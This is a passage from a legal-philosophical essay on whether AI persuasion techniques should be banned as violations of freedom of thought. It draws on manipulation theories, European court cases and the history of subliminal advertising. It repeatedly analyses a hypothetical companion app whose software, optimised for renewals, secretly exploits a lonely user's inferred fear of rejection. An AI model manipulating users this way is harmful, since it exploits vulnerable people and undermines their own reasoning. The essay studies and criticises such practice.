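The stop-smoking app resembles an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a man manipulates a friend to keep her from returning to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. He is helping her act on her own decision, but an honest way of doing so would still have been better. The smoker's case is easier to justify because he chose the method as well as the goal.

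A law based on Renzo's version would require officials to decide what counts as a good reason for someone else's choice, such as whether loneliness is a good reason to pay for a companion app. It would be strange for the state to protect freedom of thought by judging people's reasons.

Some scholars distinguish manipulation from persuasion by looking at mental abilities instead of the quality of decisions. In *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones proposed starting from the processes that make mental autonomy possible, such as control over one's own attention, and asking whether a technique circumvents them. The legal scholar Timo Istace would condemn an agent who intentionally undermines someone's autonomy by "bypassing, distorting, or disarming" the abilities behind it. A regulator could then avoid judging the user's reasons. But it would still need evidence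 that a technique such as making users feel guilty disarms these abilities, and that is partly a question about effects.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The paper treats secrecy as the essential element, and counts an influence as hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. She can take an attempt to sway her into account only if she knows about it, and in that case the decision remains hers.

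They illustrate this with a woman who loves martinis, thinks she should drink less and worries about her weight. In one version, her friends wave martinis in front of her. She may give in, but she knows what they are doing, so they have tempted her without manipulating her. In another version, her friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she decides to stay sober. These friends have manipulated her, even though the articles are accurate and she approves of her decision.

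The obvious counterexamples are tactics that everybody can see. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither does a relative who sighs that nobody ever visits. Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again in order to beat him to a promotion. Susser and his co-authors reply that this is coercion if the colleague cannot resist, and that if he can, he has acted on a bad reason. Many readers will feel that this reply misses what is wrong with the employee's behaviour.

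The reply also matters for the companion app, whose renewal message is a clear case of hidden influence because the company tailored it secretly. Suppose the company disclosed in the message that it had inferred a fear of rejection and chosen the wording accordingly. The influence would no longer be hidden, and the account would give no further reason to object, even if the message upset the user just as much. A ban based on secrecy alone would therefore only require companies to disclose what they were doing.

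It is hard to say how much a company would have to disclose. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularised "nudges" with Richard Thaler, asked whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and his co-authors think not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden, however, if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them. The tram chatbot falls between these two cases. People expect an advocate to lead with the best argument, but they may not expect the choice to be based on a file about them. If secretly selecting true articles for the martini drinker is manipulation, secretly selecting true arguments for the shopkeeper probably is too.

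The American law professor Helen Norton adds the condition that the hidden influence must be to the speaker's advantage, and Cheong adopts it in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*. This condition would clear the martini drinker's friends, who gain nothing. It would also clear a government that secretly steered citizens towards healthier food for their own good, which Alegre would not accept.

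### Exploiting weaknesses

An older definition, given by Joel Rudinow in 1978, covers open pressure better. He described manipulation as an attempt to influence someone by deception or by "playing upon a supposed weakness". Under this definition, the employee who tempts the alcoholic counts as a manipulator, and so does the companion app, with or without a disclosure.

The word "supposed" is useful to a regulator because it means the test is what the influencer believed about the target, whether or not the belief was true. If the app's software wrongly inferred that a cheerful user feared rejection, and the company wrote to him on that basis, the company would still have played on a supposed weakness. Its profile of the user would be sufficient evidence.

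But people play on each other's weaknesses all the time, often kindly. A host who notices that a guest is insecure may flatter him a little to get him talking. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts such acts as manipulation and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. The stop-smoking app is a plainer counterexample. It uses the smoker's guilt when his will is weakest, so it meets Rudinow's definition, but he asked it to. A law based on this definition would need an exception for consent.

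A ban on exploiting people's weaknesses would also have to define a weakness. Pity for a shivering dog is arguably a virtue, and a definition that treated it as a weakness would put charities that appeal to it at risk. The EU's AI Act limits the list to age, disability and social or economic situation, which may leave out a lonely man with a decent salary.

### Sunstein's account

Sunstein's definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. An influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The moon-landing chatbot engages that capacity about as fully as an influence can, and the tram chatbot gives its listeners something to think about. The companion app's message gives the user almost nothing to consider. The late-night photograph doesn't lead the smoker to reflect either, although he did reflect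 when he chose the setting.

Sunstein's definition depends on the word "sufficiently", which leaves open how much deliberation a person is owed. He accepts that manipulation can be right in an emergency, for instance to rescue a kidnapping victim. Susser and his co-authors object that if tricking the kidnapper is justified, it is hard to see why he was owed more deliberation than he got, and therefore why the trick counts as manipulation. The shelter's advertisement raises the same problem, because it is unclear how much reflection viewers of a thirty-second television spot are owed.

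Sunstein has warned that a legal right against manipulation risks being too broad, but in a 2025 book he proposed one, arguing that lawmakers can manage with an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. The philosopher Anne Barnhill similarly thinks that agreeing on what manipulation is often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. This is good advice for a technique-based ban. A legislature can describe particular practices without defining manipulation, but it then has to defend each description on its merits, because calling a practice manipulative would no longer be enough to justify banning it.

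### Direct and indirect interventions

Bublitz and the criminal lawyer Reinhard Merkel distinguish direct from indirect interventions by the physical route an influence takes to the mind. A snack company would intervene directly if it laced its crisps with an appetite stimulant, and indirectly if it printed a tempting photograph on the packet, because the photograph reaches customers through their senses. Bublitz's later chapter *Why Means Matter* argues that the law should treat the two differently because people usually have some control over what they see and hear, whereas a drug or an electric current tends to get past their resistance. The chapter recommends prohibiting direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and presuming that indirect ones are permissible, especially where they are exercises of free speech.

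In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas reaches a similar result from a different principle. He defends a right against actions that significantly alter a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Physical interference with the brain is again the most obvious violation. The principle could in theory extend to words on a screen if they worked more like conditioning than like argument. But it covers only significant alterations, so someone would have to show that the words had such an effect.

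All five cases reach people through their eyes and ears, so Bublitz's presumption favours each of them, including the companion app. To rebut that presumption, defenders of a ban would have to show that the message exploits the user's weaknesses, which raises the same problems as Rudinow's definition.

Cheong gives a reason to doubt that the physical route matters so much. Most brain technologies are visible, and a patient who agrees to stimulation knows it is meant to change his mental state, but most people who use a chatbot would not notice if it shifted their opinions. If control is what matters, a person may have more of it with an electrode he chose than with a chatbot he never thought to question. Subliminal messages are another reason for doubt, since they enter through the eyes and nobody can argue with them.

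### Exploitation in place of manipulation

In *Enslaving Minds*, Ligthart (2025) doubts that any account of manipulation can do what premise 3 requires. Most philosophers think that manipulation can sometimes be justified. A standard example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where he hid a bomb. Infringements of an absolute right can never be justified, so Ligthart argues that there cannot sensibly be an absolute right against something that is sometimes justified. He also objects that Alegre and others give no clear precedent or argument for using the word "manipulation", when the legal commentaries they cite refer to impermissible influence or interference.

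Defenders of a ban can answer the first objection by pointing to torture. Some philosophers would excuse torturing the same terrorist, yet the law forbids torture absolutely, partly because officials might misjudge which cases are the rare exceptions. So it can make sense to ban a practice absolutely even if it is sometimes excusable in theory. But this answer is convincing only for grave wrongs. Nadine Keese and Mark Leiser, who do rely on the concept of manipulation, accept that most manipulative practices are not grave enough. They would reserve the absolute right for practices that threaten mental autonomy in a fairly "global" way, judging by concealment, vulnerability and unequal power, the importance of the thoughts affected, and how often and how long the practice continues. A single renewal message would probably not meet that standard.

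Ligthart suggests looking at exploitation instead, which already underlies the absolute prohibitions of slavery and servitude. He borrows three conditions from the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic: the exploiter abuses a vulnerability, makes an excessive gain from it, and does so over a period of time. A highly addictive game that earns large profits while damaging its players' health and finances would be a strong candidate for exploitation. The companion app meets the vulnerability condition. Whether a modest fee is an excessive gain depends on what the user loses by paying it, which nobody has measured, and one message a year is hardly sustained. But Ligthart is unsure that duration should matter, because someone who secretly gives another person a drug that makes them fall in love needs only a moment to do it.

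The change of concept would alter the role of consent. Nobody can validly agree to be a slave, so on this approach a user's agreement might not excuse severe exploitation of his mind. The stop-smoking app would still be allowed, but for a different reason. Ligthart considers technology that plays on people's weaknesses to help them quit, and thinks the small loss of pleasure is plausibly proportionate to the benefit. Yet he admits that weighing gains against losses fits awkwardly with an absolute right, and that nobody can do it in the abstract. The need for specific facts is the bigger problem for a technique-based ban, because lawmakers would have to prohibit a method before anyone knows who gained and who lost.

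### How judges treated missionaries

Long before chatbots became a concern, the European Court of Human Rights had to separate persuasion from improper influence in a case about a Greek law that in effect banned certain techniques. The law made it a crime to try to intrude on the beliefs of someone of another faith through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of the person's inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. The offence covered attempts, so a prosecutor did not have to show that anyone had converted.

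*Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) concerned a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek courts convicted of proselytism after he called on the wife of an Orthodox cantor in Crete and talked to her about religion. The European Court of Human Rights distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from "improper proselytism", which might involve offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even violence or brainwashing. It accepted that a state could punish the improper kind. But the Greek judges had mostly repeated the statute's wording without saying what was improper about how Kokkinakis had tried to convince his neighbour, and the court found that the conviction violated his freedom of religion.

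*Larissis v. Greece* (1998) concerned three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert both airmen under their command and civilians. The court upheld the convictions for approaching the airmen. Nobody had shown that the officers used threats or inducements, but a subordinate cannot easily walk away from a superior, so a conversation that would be harmless between civilians can become undue pressure in the military. The court found that the convictions for approaching the civilians violated the officers' rights. One civilian was a woman whose marriage was breaking down, but the court was not satisfied that her state of mind called for special protection or that the officers had put improper pressure on her, and it noted that she had later been able to leave their church.

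These judgments give premise 4 some support. A court can assess the means of influence without asking whether they worked, and *Kokkinakis* shows that it will need specific facts about the method, which a company's records could supply. *Larissis* is less helpful because it made the relationship between the parties decisive, so the same words were lawful or unlawful depending on who spoke them to whom. In the case of the woman with the failing marriage, the judges also treated her eventual break from the group as a sign that the pressure had not been improper, which makes efficacy relevant as evidence. Both cases concerned the qualified right to manifest a religion. The judges decided how far a state may restrict missionaries, and did not say that an absolute right required Greece to protect their listeners.

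### Whether a failed attempt is manipulation

Saying that a company manipulated someone but had no effect on him sounds odd in ordinary English. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept that "manipulate" implies success, and they compare it with "deceive". A man can lie without being believed, but he deceives only the people who believe him. Likewise, a company whose message has no effect on a user has only tried to manipulate him. If that is right, premise 3 covers only successful manipulation, and a regulator would have to find out what went on in the user's head.

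This weakens the case for a ban less than it first seems to, because a technique succeeds if it affects how a person decides, even if the decision stays the same. Suppose the companion app's user lay awake feeling guilty about the message and then renewed, as he had always intended. The app manipulated him, although it made no extra sale. Flat sales therefore don't prove that a technique failed in this sense.

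Other philosophers define manipulation in terms of an attempt. Rudinow defined the attempt to manipulate, and Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that manipulative action "is the attempt" to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, for example by making a belief false or an emotion inappropriate. Susser and his co-authors instead focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, so a regulator could act against such a practice without identifying a victim.

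The two solutions differ over hopeless techniques. A company might word its appeals according to users' star signs, sincerely believing that this gives it power over them. It is trying to manipulate them, but no reasonable person would expect it to succeed. A law against attempts would cover this company, whereas a law against manipulative practices would require at least some grounds for thinking that the method could work. In both cases, lawmakers could not justify banning failures simply by saying that manipulation is banned. They would need a further reason, either that the attempt itself wrongs the person or that the risk is serious enough.

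### What an inspector could tell from the design

The table shows the result of applying each account to the five cases. "Yes" means the influence is wrong under that account, at least provisionally. The last column shows whether an inspector could apply the account from a product's design and records, without studying its effects on users.

| Account | Companion app | Tram arguments | Moon-landing chatbot | Shelter advertisement | Stop-smoking app | Design enough? |
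|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheed's four factors | Yes, unless harm is required | Unclear | No | No | No | Except for actual harm |
| Subverting reason (Renzo) | Yes | No, if nothing important is missing | No | No, if the pity fits the facts | Probably not | Partly |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, while the tailoring is secret | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Playing on weakness (Rudinow) | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
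| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
| Direct intervention (Bublitz) | No, unless exploitation rebuts the presumption | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exploitation (Ligthart) | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No |

Bublitz's distinction is the easiest to apply, since engineers can readily distinguish an electrode from a screen, but by itself it rules out none of the five. Rudinow's definition suits personalized software best, because the company's own records show which weakness the software inferred and used. To test for hidden influence, an inspector would compare those records with what the user could see, and might have to ask some ordinary users what they would have guessed. Renzo's and Sunstein's accounts need much the same evidence but depend more on the inspector's opinion of whether a message offers good enough reasons or invites enough thought.

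*Larissis* suggests that a technique's design alone can never show whether it is manipulative, because so much depends on the recipient. This is less of a problem with personalized persuasion than it was with missionaries. The software selects a message based on what it has inferred about the recipient, so the company's own files describe the recipient's situation, or at least what the company took it to be.

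Intention is harder to find in the companion company's files. Susser and his co-authors count influence as manipulation only if the influencer intends it to be hidden, but perhaps nobody at the company ever decided to exploit loneliness. The engineers may have set the software to maximise renewals, and trial and error may have led it to use guilt on lonely people because that worked. Michael Klenk's definition would cover these engineers, because he regards manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. An instruction to maximise renewals, with no check on how, is fairly good evidence of that negligence, and it would be in the company's code.

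Premise 4 is thus easiest to defend for a narrow class of techniques that secretly use an inferred weakness to influence someone who has not asked to be influenced. The companion app's message fits this description. The tram arguments are secret but don't exploit a weakness, the smoker requested his treatment, and the chatbot and the shelter work openly, so a rule limited to this class would spare all four. But because the rule would cover only secret techniques, the companion company could escape it by telling the user what it had inferred and then sending the same message.

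## Reasons to ban a technique before it is shown to work

Even if an inspector finds in a company's records a technique that secretly uses a weakness inferred about a person, the company can reply that nobody has shown the technique to work. According to Premise 5, a credible threat of interference with thought justifies a ban anyway. Defenders of the premise can argue that the attempt is wrong in itself, that waiting for proof is reckless, that people under hidden influence can never supply the proof, and that lawmakers banned subliminal advertising on no better evidence. Some of these arguments support a permanent ban, while others support only a provisional ban or a duty to test the technique.

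### Trying to take over someone's thinking

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into a stranger's home while the owner is out and napping in the bed. He doesn't damage the lock, brings his own clean sheets and leaves everything as he found it. The owner loses nothing and never finds out. Ripstein thinks the nap still wrongs the owner, because the owner has the right to decide how others use the house. Someone who accepts this about a house could easily accept it about a mind. If the company behind the companion app uses a man's fear of rejection to get him to renew his subscription, it has treated that fear as its own to use, even if he would have renewed anyway.

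Ripstein's example shows that an intrusion can be wrong without causing harm, but because his intruder did get into the house, it leaves open whether a failed attempt is also wrong. Defenders of a ban can turn to the criminal law for support on that point. England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 punishes anyone who goes beyond mere preparation for a serious offence, even if the facts made the offence impossible. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who believed he was handling illegal drugs, although the packages held only harmless vegetable matter. In *State v. Smith* (1993), a New Jersey appeal court went further, upholding the attempted murder conviction of a prisoner with HIV who had bitten a guard. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove that a bite could transmit the virus.

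*Smith* is close to what Alegre wants, since the court punished an attempt without settling whether the method worked, but it doesn't fully support her claim. States punish attempts because the offender is blameworthy and may try again, and neither reason implies that the target's rights were violated. A burglar who tries a locked door and walks away has committed a crime, but the householder usually can't sue him. The law of attempts therefore shows that a state may ban failed manipulation to protect freedom of thought, but not that failed manipulation breaches the right. This matters because a measure that protects a right has to be proportionate, whereas a breach of an absolute right can be banned without further argument.

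Attempts also require intention. Under English law, someone who is only careless about whether people die is not guilty of attempted murder, and the companion company's files may show only carelessness.

A critic can also point to attempts that could never succeed. Few people would want to imprison a man who sticks pins into a doll, sincerely hoping to kill his neighbour. German law allows a court to waive punishment when an attempt could not possibly have worked and the offender failed to see this only through gross ignorance. By the same reasoning, the critic can argue, the state should not prosecute a company that words its appeals according to users' star signs. If defenders of a ban agree, they have to ask whether a technique has some realistic prospect of working, which makes efficacy relevant again.

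Ripstein's approach offers a better answer than the law of attempts. The man with the doll takes nothing that belongs to his neighbour, but the companion company takes what a user confided about his loneliness and uses it to sell to him, whether or not this makes him buy. On this view that use is itself wrong, so a legislator could ban it without knowing how well guilt works on lonely people. This reasoning supports a ban only on personalized techniques that exploit what a company has learned or inferred about someone's inner life, not on a manipulative message sent in identical form to everybody.

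### Precaution

Someone who thinks that only a successful intrusion violates the right can still favour a ban because the intrusion might succeed. The UNESCO definition that Alegre adopts covers harm that threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate consideration of human rights. It applies even when the cause and extent of the harm are uncertain. Alegre argues that technology able to interfere with freedom of thought clearly meets this definition.

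The definition requires scientific grounds and a proportionate response. Whoever invokes it must also consider the good and bad consequences of the response and the moral implications of doing nothing. Analysis must continue after the decision so that the measure can be reviewed. The people affected should take part in choosing the measure.

The companion app's renewal message probably passes the plausibility test. De Freitas and his co-authors found that emotional appeals kept companion app users chatting after they had said goodbye, so a similar appeal might well affect a decision to renew. The star-sign company would fail the test. How plausible the threat is for AI persuasion in general depends on the experiments.

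A ban is harder to justify as proportionate. The "actions" required by the UNESCO definition could be a warning label or an independent audit. Alegre suggests as a template the five levels of regulation proposed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which range from leaving harmless systems alone to banning the most dangerous. She would put systems that interfere with freedom of thought in the highest level. But someone has to decide which systems do that, and nothing in the scheme justifies treating a renewal message and a programme of mass political indoctrination alike.

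Under the requirement of review, the state should lift a precautionary ban if good trials repeatedly find that the technique does not affect people's thinking. Alegre's claim that efforts to get inside people's minds need not succeed would support keeping the ban, because using an ineffective technique would still be an attempt. A legislature that relied on both ideas would need to know which one justified each ban before deciding what evidence should end it.

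Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that most decisions carry risks on every side, so a strict precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting. A medicines regulator that delays a drug to rule out side effects leaves patients untreated. A ban on manipulative AI carries similar risks. If it covered all software that infers emotions and adjusts its words to them, it could stop a crisis service from recognising that a caller was suicidal, or deter a small developer from building the stop-smoking app. It would also give officials a new power over communication, which could itself threaten freedom of thought. The precautionary principle alone is not enough to decide whether that risk outweighs the risk of manipulation.

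Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe, and defenders of a ban can argue that AI influence could cause one. A society whose members had lost the ability to think for themselves might be unable to notice or reverse the loss. This argument has some force against a system that selects the news for a whole population, but little against a subscription notice that uses guilt, because someone who renews out of guilt can cancel next year.

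For the companion app, the case for precaution depends largely on how little the company would lose under a ban. It could still send a renewal notice, describe what the service offers and charge for it. It would only have to stop using a customer's fear of rejection to choose its words. Precaution is therefore a reasonable ground for banning narrow techniques that are easy to replace. It is a weaker ground for broader bans that cover methods that also do people good.

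### Influence that nobody notices

Defenders of a ban can also question whether it is fair to ask for proof. Unlike the victim of a boiler explosion, someone whose mind a hidden message has changed will usually not know it happened and will think the decision was his own. *Judicial Recognition and Control of New Media Techniques*, an American law review comment about what it called the "subliminal tort", also pointed out that injured people have to fit their claims into a category that courts recognise, and that no existing category was made for this kind of claim.

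Such a claim is hard to prove, as two Nevada families found when they sued the heavy metal band Judas Priest. They argued that the words "do it", hidden in a song, had led two young men to shoot themselves in 1985. After a trial in 1990, the judge found that the supposed words were a chance combination of sounds, and that the scientific evidence did not establish that subliminal messages could cause such drastic behavior. Neither young man could have testified that the song had affected him, because under the families' theory he would not have known.

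A simple example shows why individuals would lose in court even when the influence is real. Suppose that 50 out of every 100 users renew after a plain notice, and 52 out of every 100 renew after a guilt-inducing message. If the message puts nobody off, it made the difference for 2 of the 52. Each of them could then show only about a 4% chance that the message changed his decision. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so all 52 would lose. A company that sent the message to a million such users would gain 20,000 renewals.

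The critic replies that the evidence doesn't have to come from individual users. A controlled experiment could send the plain notice to one random group and the tailored message to another. With about 10,000 people in each group, it would have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52%, which no user could notice alone. So hidden influence may be a reason to require experiments and give regulators access to the results, rather than to give up on evidence.

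This is a good objection, but the company controls the experiment. The companion company has never compared its messages and has no incentive to start if a positive result would make them illegal. Outsiders can't easily run the comparison, because they lack the company's users and its eight months of private conversations with each of them. The software's wording may also change within a month of a test. And an experiment that counts renewals will miss the user who lay awake feeling guilty and then did what he had always meant to do, unless the researchers also ask him how he decided.

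Alegre argued that Facebook should never have run its experiment on users' moods if it interfered with their freedom of thought. The same objection would apply to a regulator that ordered companies to manipulate 10,000 people to measure the effects. The regulator could avoid this objection by using volunteers who agreed in advance to receive messages whose purpose the researchers would explain only afterwards, though people who know they are in a study may be more on their guard.

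These difficulties justify requiring the company to produce the evidence, just as medicines regulators require a manufacturer to test a drug before selling it. The difficulties don't justify a ban that would stand whatever the tests found. If a careful trial showed that a message did not affect people's decisions or reasoning, its effects would no longer be hidden, and the only remaining reason to ban it would be an objection to the attempt itself. Few companies would fight to keep sending a message that had been shown not to influence people.

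### The popcorn experiment

On 12 September 1957, as B&T recounts, a market researcher called James Vicary told a press conference in New York that he had flashed advertising slogans during a film, too fast for the audience to notice, and that sales in the cinema had jumped. According to *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008), the film was *Picnic* and the words "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" appeared every five seconds for 1/3,000 of a second. Vicary said sales rose by 57.7% and 18.1%, although accounts disagree about which figure was for popcorn and which was for Coke. He expected people to be pleased, because invisible flashes could replace irritating commercials.

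They were alarmed instead. Time reported that John C. Doerfer, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had assured an outraged Utah congressman that the agency, which regulates American broadcasting, was investigating. Vicary told Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) that he did not fear regulation and only wanted to know "the rules of the road". He added that the messages could reach only psychologically receptive viewers.

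Subliminal advertising soon did badly in tests. The Canadian broadcaster CBC flashed "phone now" during a television programme in early 1958, and the number of calls did not rise. When it asked viewers to guess the message, many wrote that they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn. A television station in Indianapolis flashed subliminal advertisements for a food product for a week, and sales went up by 1%, which could easily have been chance. In another week it ran ordinary commercials designed to attract as much attention as possible, and sales went up by 282%.

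In 1962 Vicary told the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful, and he called his invention a "gimmick". Many later accounts go further and say he admitted making up the results. He never published the study in a scientific journal, and it had no control group.

Later laboratory work gave the general idea some support. In 2006 the Dutch psychologists Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the brand name of an iced tea for 23 milliseconds at a time while volunteers did a visual task. When the volunteers then chose between that tea and mineral water, those who had been shown the name were more likely to choose the tea, but only if they were already thirsty. Ornes described research of this period as credible evidence that subliminal advertising could work. But the setting made an effect much easier to produce, because the volunteers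 chose between two drinks straight after the flashes, with no other advertising to distract them.

Vicary's remark about receptive viewers has held up better than most of his claims. A cinema has to flash its message at everyone because it cannot tell who is thirsty, whereas a companion app can infer which users are lonely and on which evening. If weak messages work mainly on people who already have the relevant need, a method that failed on mass audiences might work when personalized. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to conclude from the Indianapolis result that hidden influence is harmless.

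### How governments responded

Britain's first case came in 1958, when the commercial broadcaster Television Wales and the West (TWW) flashed the words "keep watching" at its viewers, without advertising a product. That October, according to a letter in The National Archives' *Subliminal advertising*, a minister asked the Postmaster General, Ernest Marples, for a clearer legal position before Parliament returned. A fortnight later, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, Marples answered that subliminal advertising would be contrary to the Television Act 1954. The regulator also prohibited all subliminal transmissions in its programmes, except possibly in scientific programmes that examined the technique openly. TWW maintained that its viewers could plainly see the words, and had stopped using them.

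The paragraph of the Act that Marples relied on, which Parliament had passed three years before Vicary's press conference, required advertisements to be clearly distinguishable as such and separate from the rest of the programme. A flash that nobody can see breaks that rule however little it affects the audience, so Marples did not need a theory of how it worked on the mind. When the Labour MP John Stonehouse asked the next day for a ban on the technique in all forms of communication, the trade minister, Sir David Eccles, declined. He said in Hansard (1958) that cinemas were a matter for local licensing authorities, although he would look at imported horror films if they used such practices and "they are found to be bad".

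Later British advertising rules came closer to what Alegre wants. They forbade any device that "exploits the possibility" of influencing viewers who are not fully aware of it, so they covered devices that had not been shown to work.

In the United States, the networks and the National Association of Broadcasters banned subliminal advertisements in June 1958, before the government acted. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* suggests that advertisers found the technique easy to denounce because it did not seem to work. A panel at that year's convention of the American Psychological Association saw no "visible danger to the general public" and little chance that the method would ever work.

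The subject came back at Christmas 1973, when viewers complained about a television advertisement for the game Husker-Du. Someone had superimposed the words "GET IT" on it, according to Schiller's *Subliminal Messages*. The FCC issued a public notice in January 1974 and still listed it in its regulations years later. Its guidance to broadcasters, reproduced in *The FCC's viewpoint on "subliminal techniques" in radio and TV*, comes closest to a direct precedent for premise 5. It opposes the use of subliminal techniques "regardless of whether it is effective", on the grounds that such a broadcast is meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, also considers these techniques inherently deceptive, according to Truth in Advertising.

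European law took a similar position in 1989, when the directive on cross-border television banned subliminal techniques in advertising. Article 9 of the current Audiovisual Media Services Directive repeats the ban, and a Council of Europe study of national advertising laws explains that the directive covers on-demand services and video-sharing platforms as well as television. The ban does not depend on whether the technique influenced or hurt anyone. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) reports that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on such practices refer to Article 9 and give the example of an AI system that flashes text or images during a video. The AI Act, however, bans subliminal techniques only if further conditions about distortion and harm are met.

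There have been very few cases of subliminal advertising to act on. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, from the American advertising agencies' association (4A's), states that no evidence shows wide use of the technique. The association has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the record. During the 2000 presidential election, a Republican television advertisement about prescription drugs showed the word "rats" for a fraction of a second, as part of the word "bureaucrats". Two Democratic senators complained. The FCC answered them in a 2001 letter, *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux*, and did not penalise the stations.

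The FCC also once made an exception to its rule. Time reported that in 1978 it allowed a station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas, to broadcast a subliminal message in an emergency. Police hoped the message would prompt a serial killer to contact them, but they did not catch him until 2005. Anyone who thought subliminal messages violated an absolute right would have had to refuse the broadcast, even if it might help catch a murderer. The FCC evidently thought a good enough reason could override its rule.

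### Whether the precedent transfers

The dates suggest that these bans were not a panic over a hoax. The FCC issued its notice twelve years after Vicary's interview, and the European directive came fifteen years after that. Lawmakers had ample time to learn that the popcorn figures were worthless, and they banned the technique anyway. The precedent therefore shows that democratic states will prohibit a method of influence without proof that it works.

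The same reasoning applies less clearly to AI. Lawmakers could ban subliminal slogans without asking how dangerous they were, because the ban took almost nothing of value away. Broadcasters could still show the same messages at a speed people can read. But personalized persuasion has many honest uses, such as showing a shopkeeper the arguments about a tram line that concern his shop. A ban that covered those uses would need a much stronger justification than the ban on subliminal slogans did.

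Defenders of a ban can reply that the law could cover only the secret use of an inferred weakness on someone who has not asked for it. Such a law would not ban the tram arguments. The practices it did ban would be rather like subliminal advertising, since the companion company has no more need to play on a man's loneliness than a cinema has to flash slogans at him. But these practices have slightly more good uses than subliminal advertising does, so the law would need an exception, which Article 9 of the directive does not, for services such as the crisis line.

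Inspectors would also have to check the companion app differently from the tape. Anyone with the tape can go through it frame by frame and find the words "GET IT", although TWW's defence shows that people may still argue about what viewers could see. No single message from the app would look suspicious. Truth in Advertising asks how anyone can police a practice that the conscious mind does not detect. For personalized software, inspectors would need access to the company's systems.

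The bans also provide limited support for the legal theory behind Alegre's proposal. The British authorities relied on a rule about labelling advertisements and the American authorities on deception, so neither had to decide whether the technique intruded on the inner forum. A lawmaker following this precedent could ban secret emotional targeting as a kind of hidden advertising, without mentioning freedom of thought in the statute.

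### What the Spanish court decided

Alegre cites a more recent Spanish judgment, about political profiling, as judicial recognition of the link between data protection and freedom of thought. In 2018 Spain's parliament amended the electoral law to let political parties collect personal data on people's political opinions as part of their electoral activities. The amendment's sponsors had said they wanted to prevent another Cambridge Analytica, the scandal over the use of Facebook data in election campaigns. The national ombudsman thought the amendment would do the opposite and challenged it. Spain's Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 22 May 2019, in judgment 76/2019.

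The court annulled the provision for three reasons. Parliament had not specified the public interest that the data collection would serve, had set almost no limits on it, and had not written adequate safeguards into the law. Each failure separately violated the right to the protection of personal data. The judges said that this right is not absolute and that a law may restrict it for a sufficiently precise and legitimate purpose. The ombudsman had also invoked ideological freedom, the Spanish constitution's counterpart to freedom of thought. The court described data protection as a means of protecting that freedom and noted that nobody may be compelled to declare their ideology. It found it unnecessary to rule on the complaint about ideological freedom because it had already annulled the provision.

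The court left parliament free to pass a new law allowing political profiling if it has a clear purpose, proper limits and safeguards. The judgment therefore does not establish an absolute right against the practice. The court also did not need to find that microtargeting manipulates voters.

One part of the reasoning does support premise 5. The court said that it did not need grounds to suspect that the data would harm anybody's private life or exercise of rights. It found the violation in the danger that the vague law created for everyone whose data the parties might collect. A constitutional court has therefore found a breach of a qualified right without proof of efficacy or harm. Opponents of emotional profiling may have an easier time in court with data protection than with the untested absolute right.

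### Absolute rights and small risks

Precaution and the hidden-effect argument both concern acts that might interfere with thought. Philosophers have found that absolute prohibitions are hard to apply under this kind of uncertainty. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised the problem with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. If he means to kill them, shooting him may be permissible, but if he has no idea what he is doing, it may count as intentionally killing an innocent person. Nobody can tell which is true. Someone who thinks that killing the innocent is absolutely wrong has to say how confident one must be of the skier's guilt before shooting him.

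Huemer (2010) generalises the problem in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* and considers three rules an absolutist might adopt. All three can be applied to messages instead of skiers.

One rule would forbid any act that has any chance of violating the right to freedom of thought. It would forbid nearly all communication, because almost everything people say to each other carries that risk. A charity's letter may reach someone who has just been bereaved, and a preacher may unknowingly play on a listener's secret shame.

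Another reading of the absolute right to freedom of thought forbids only acts that are certain to violate it. Since hardly anything is certain, a right that is called absolute would almost never apply.

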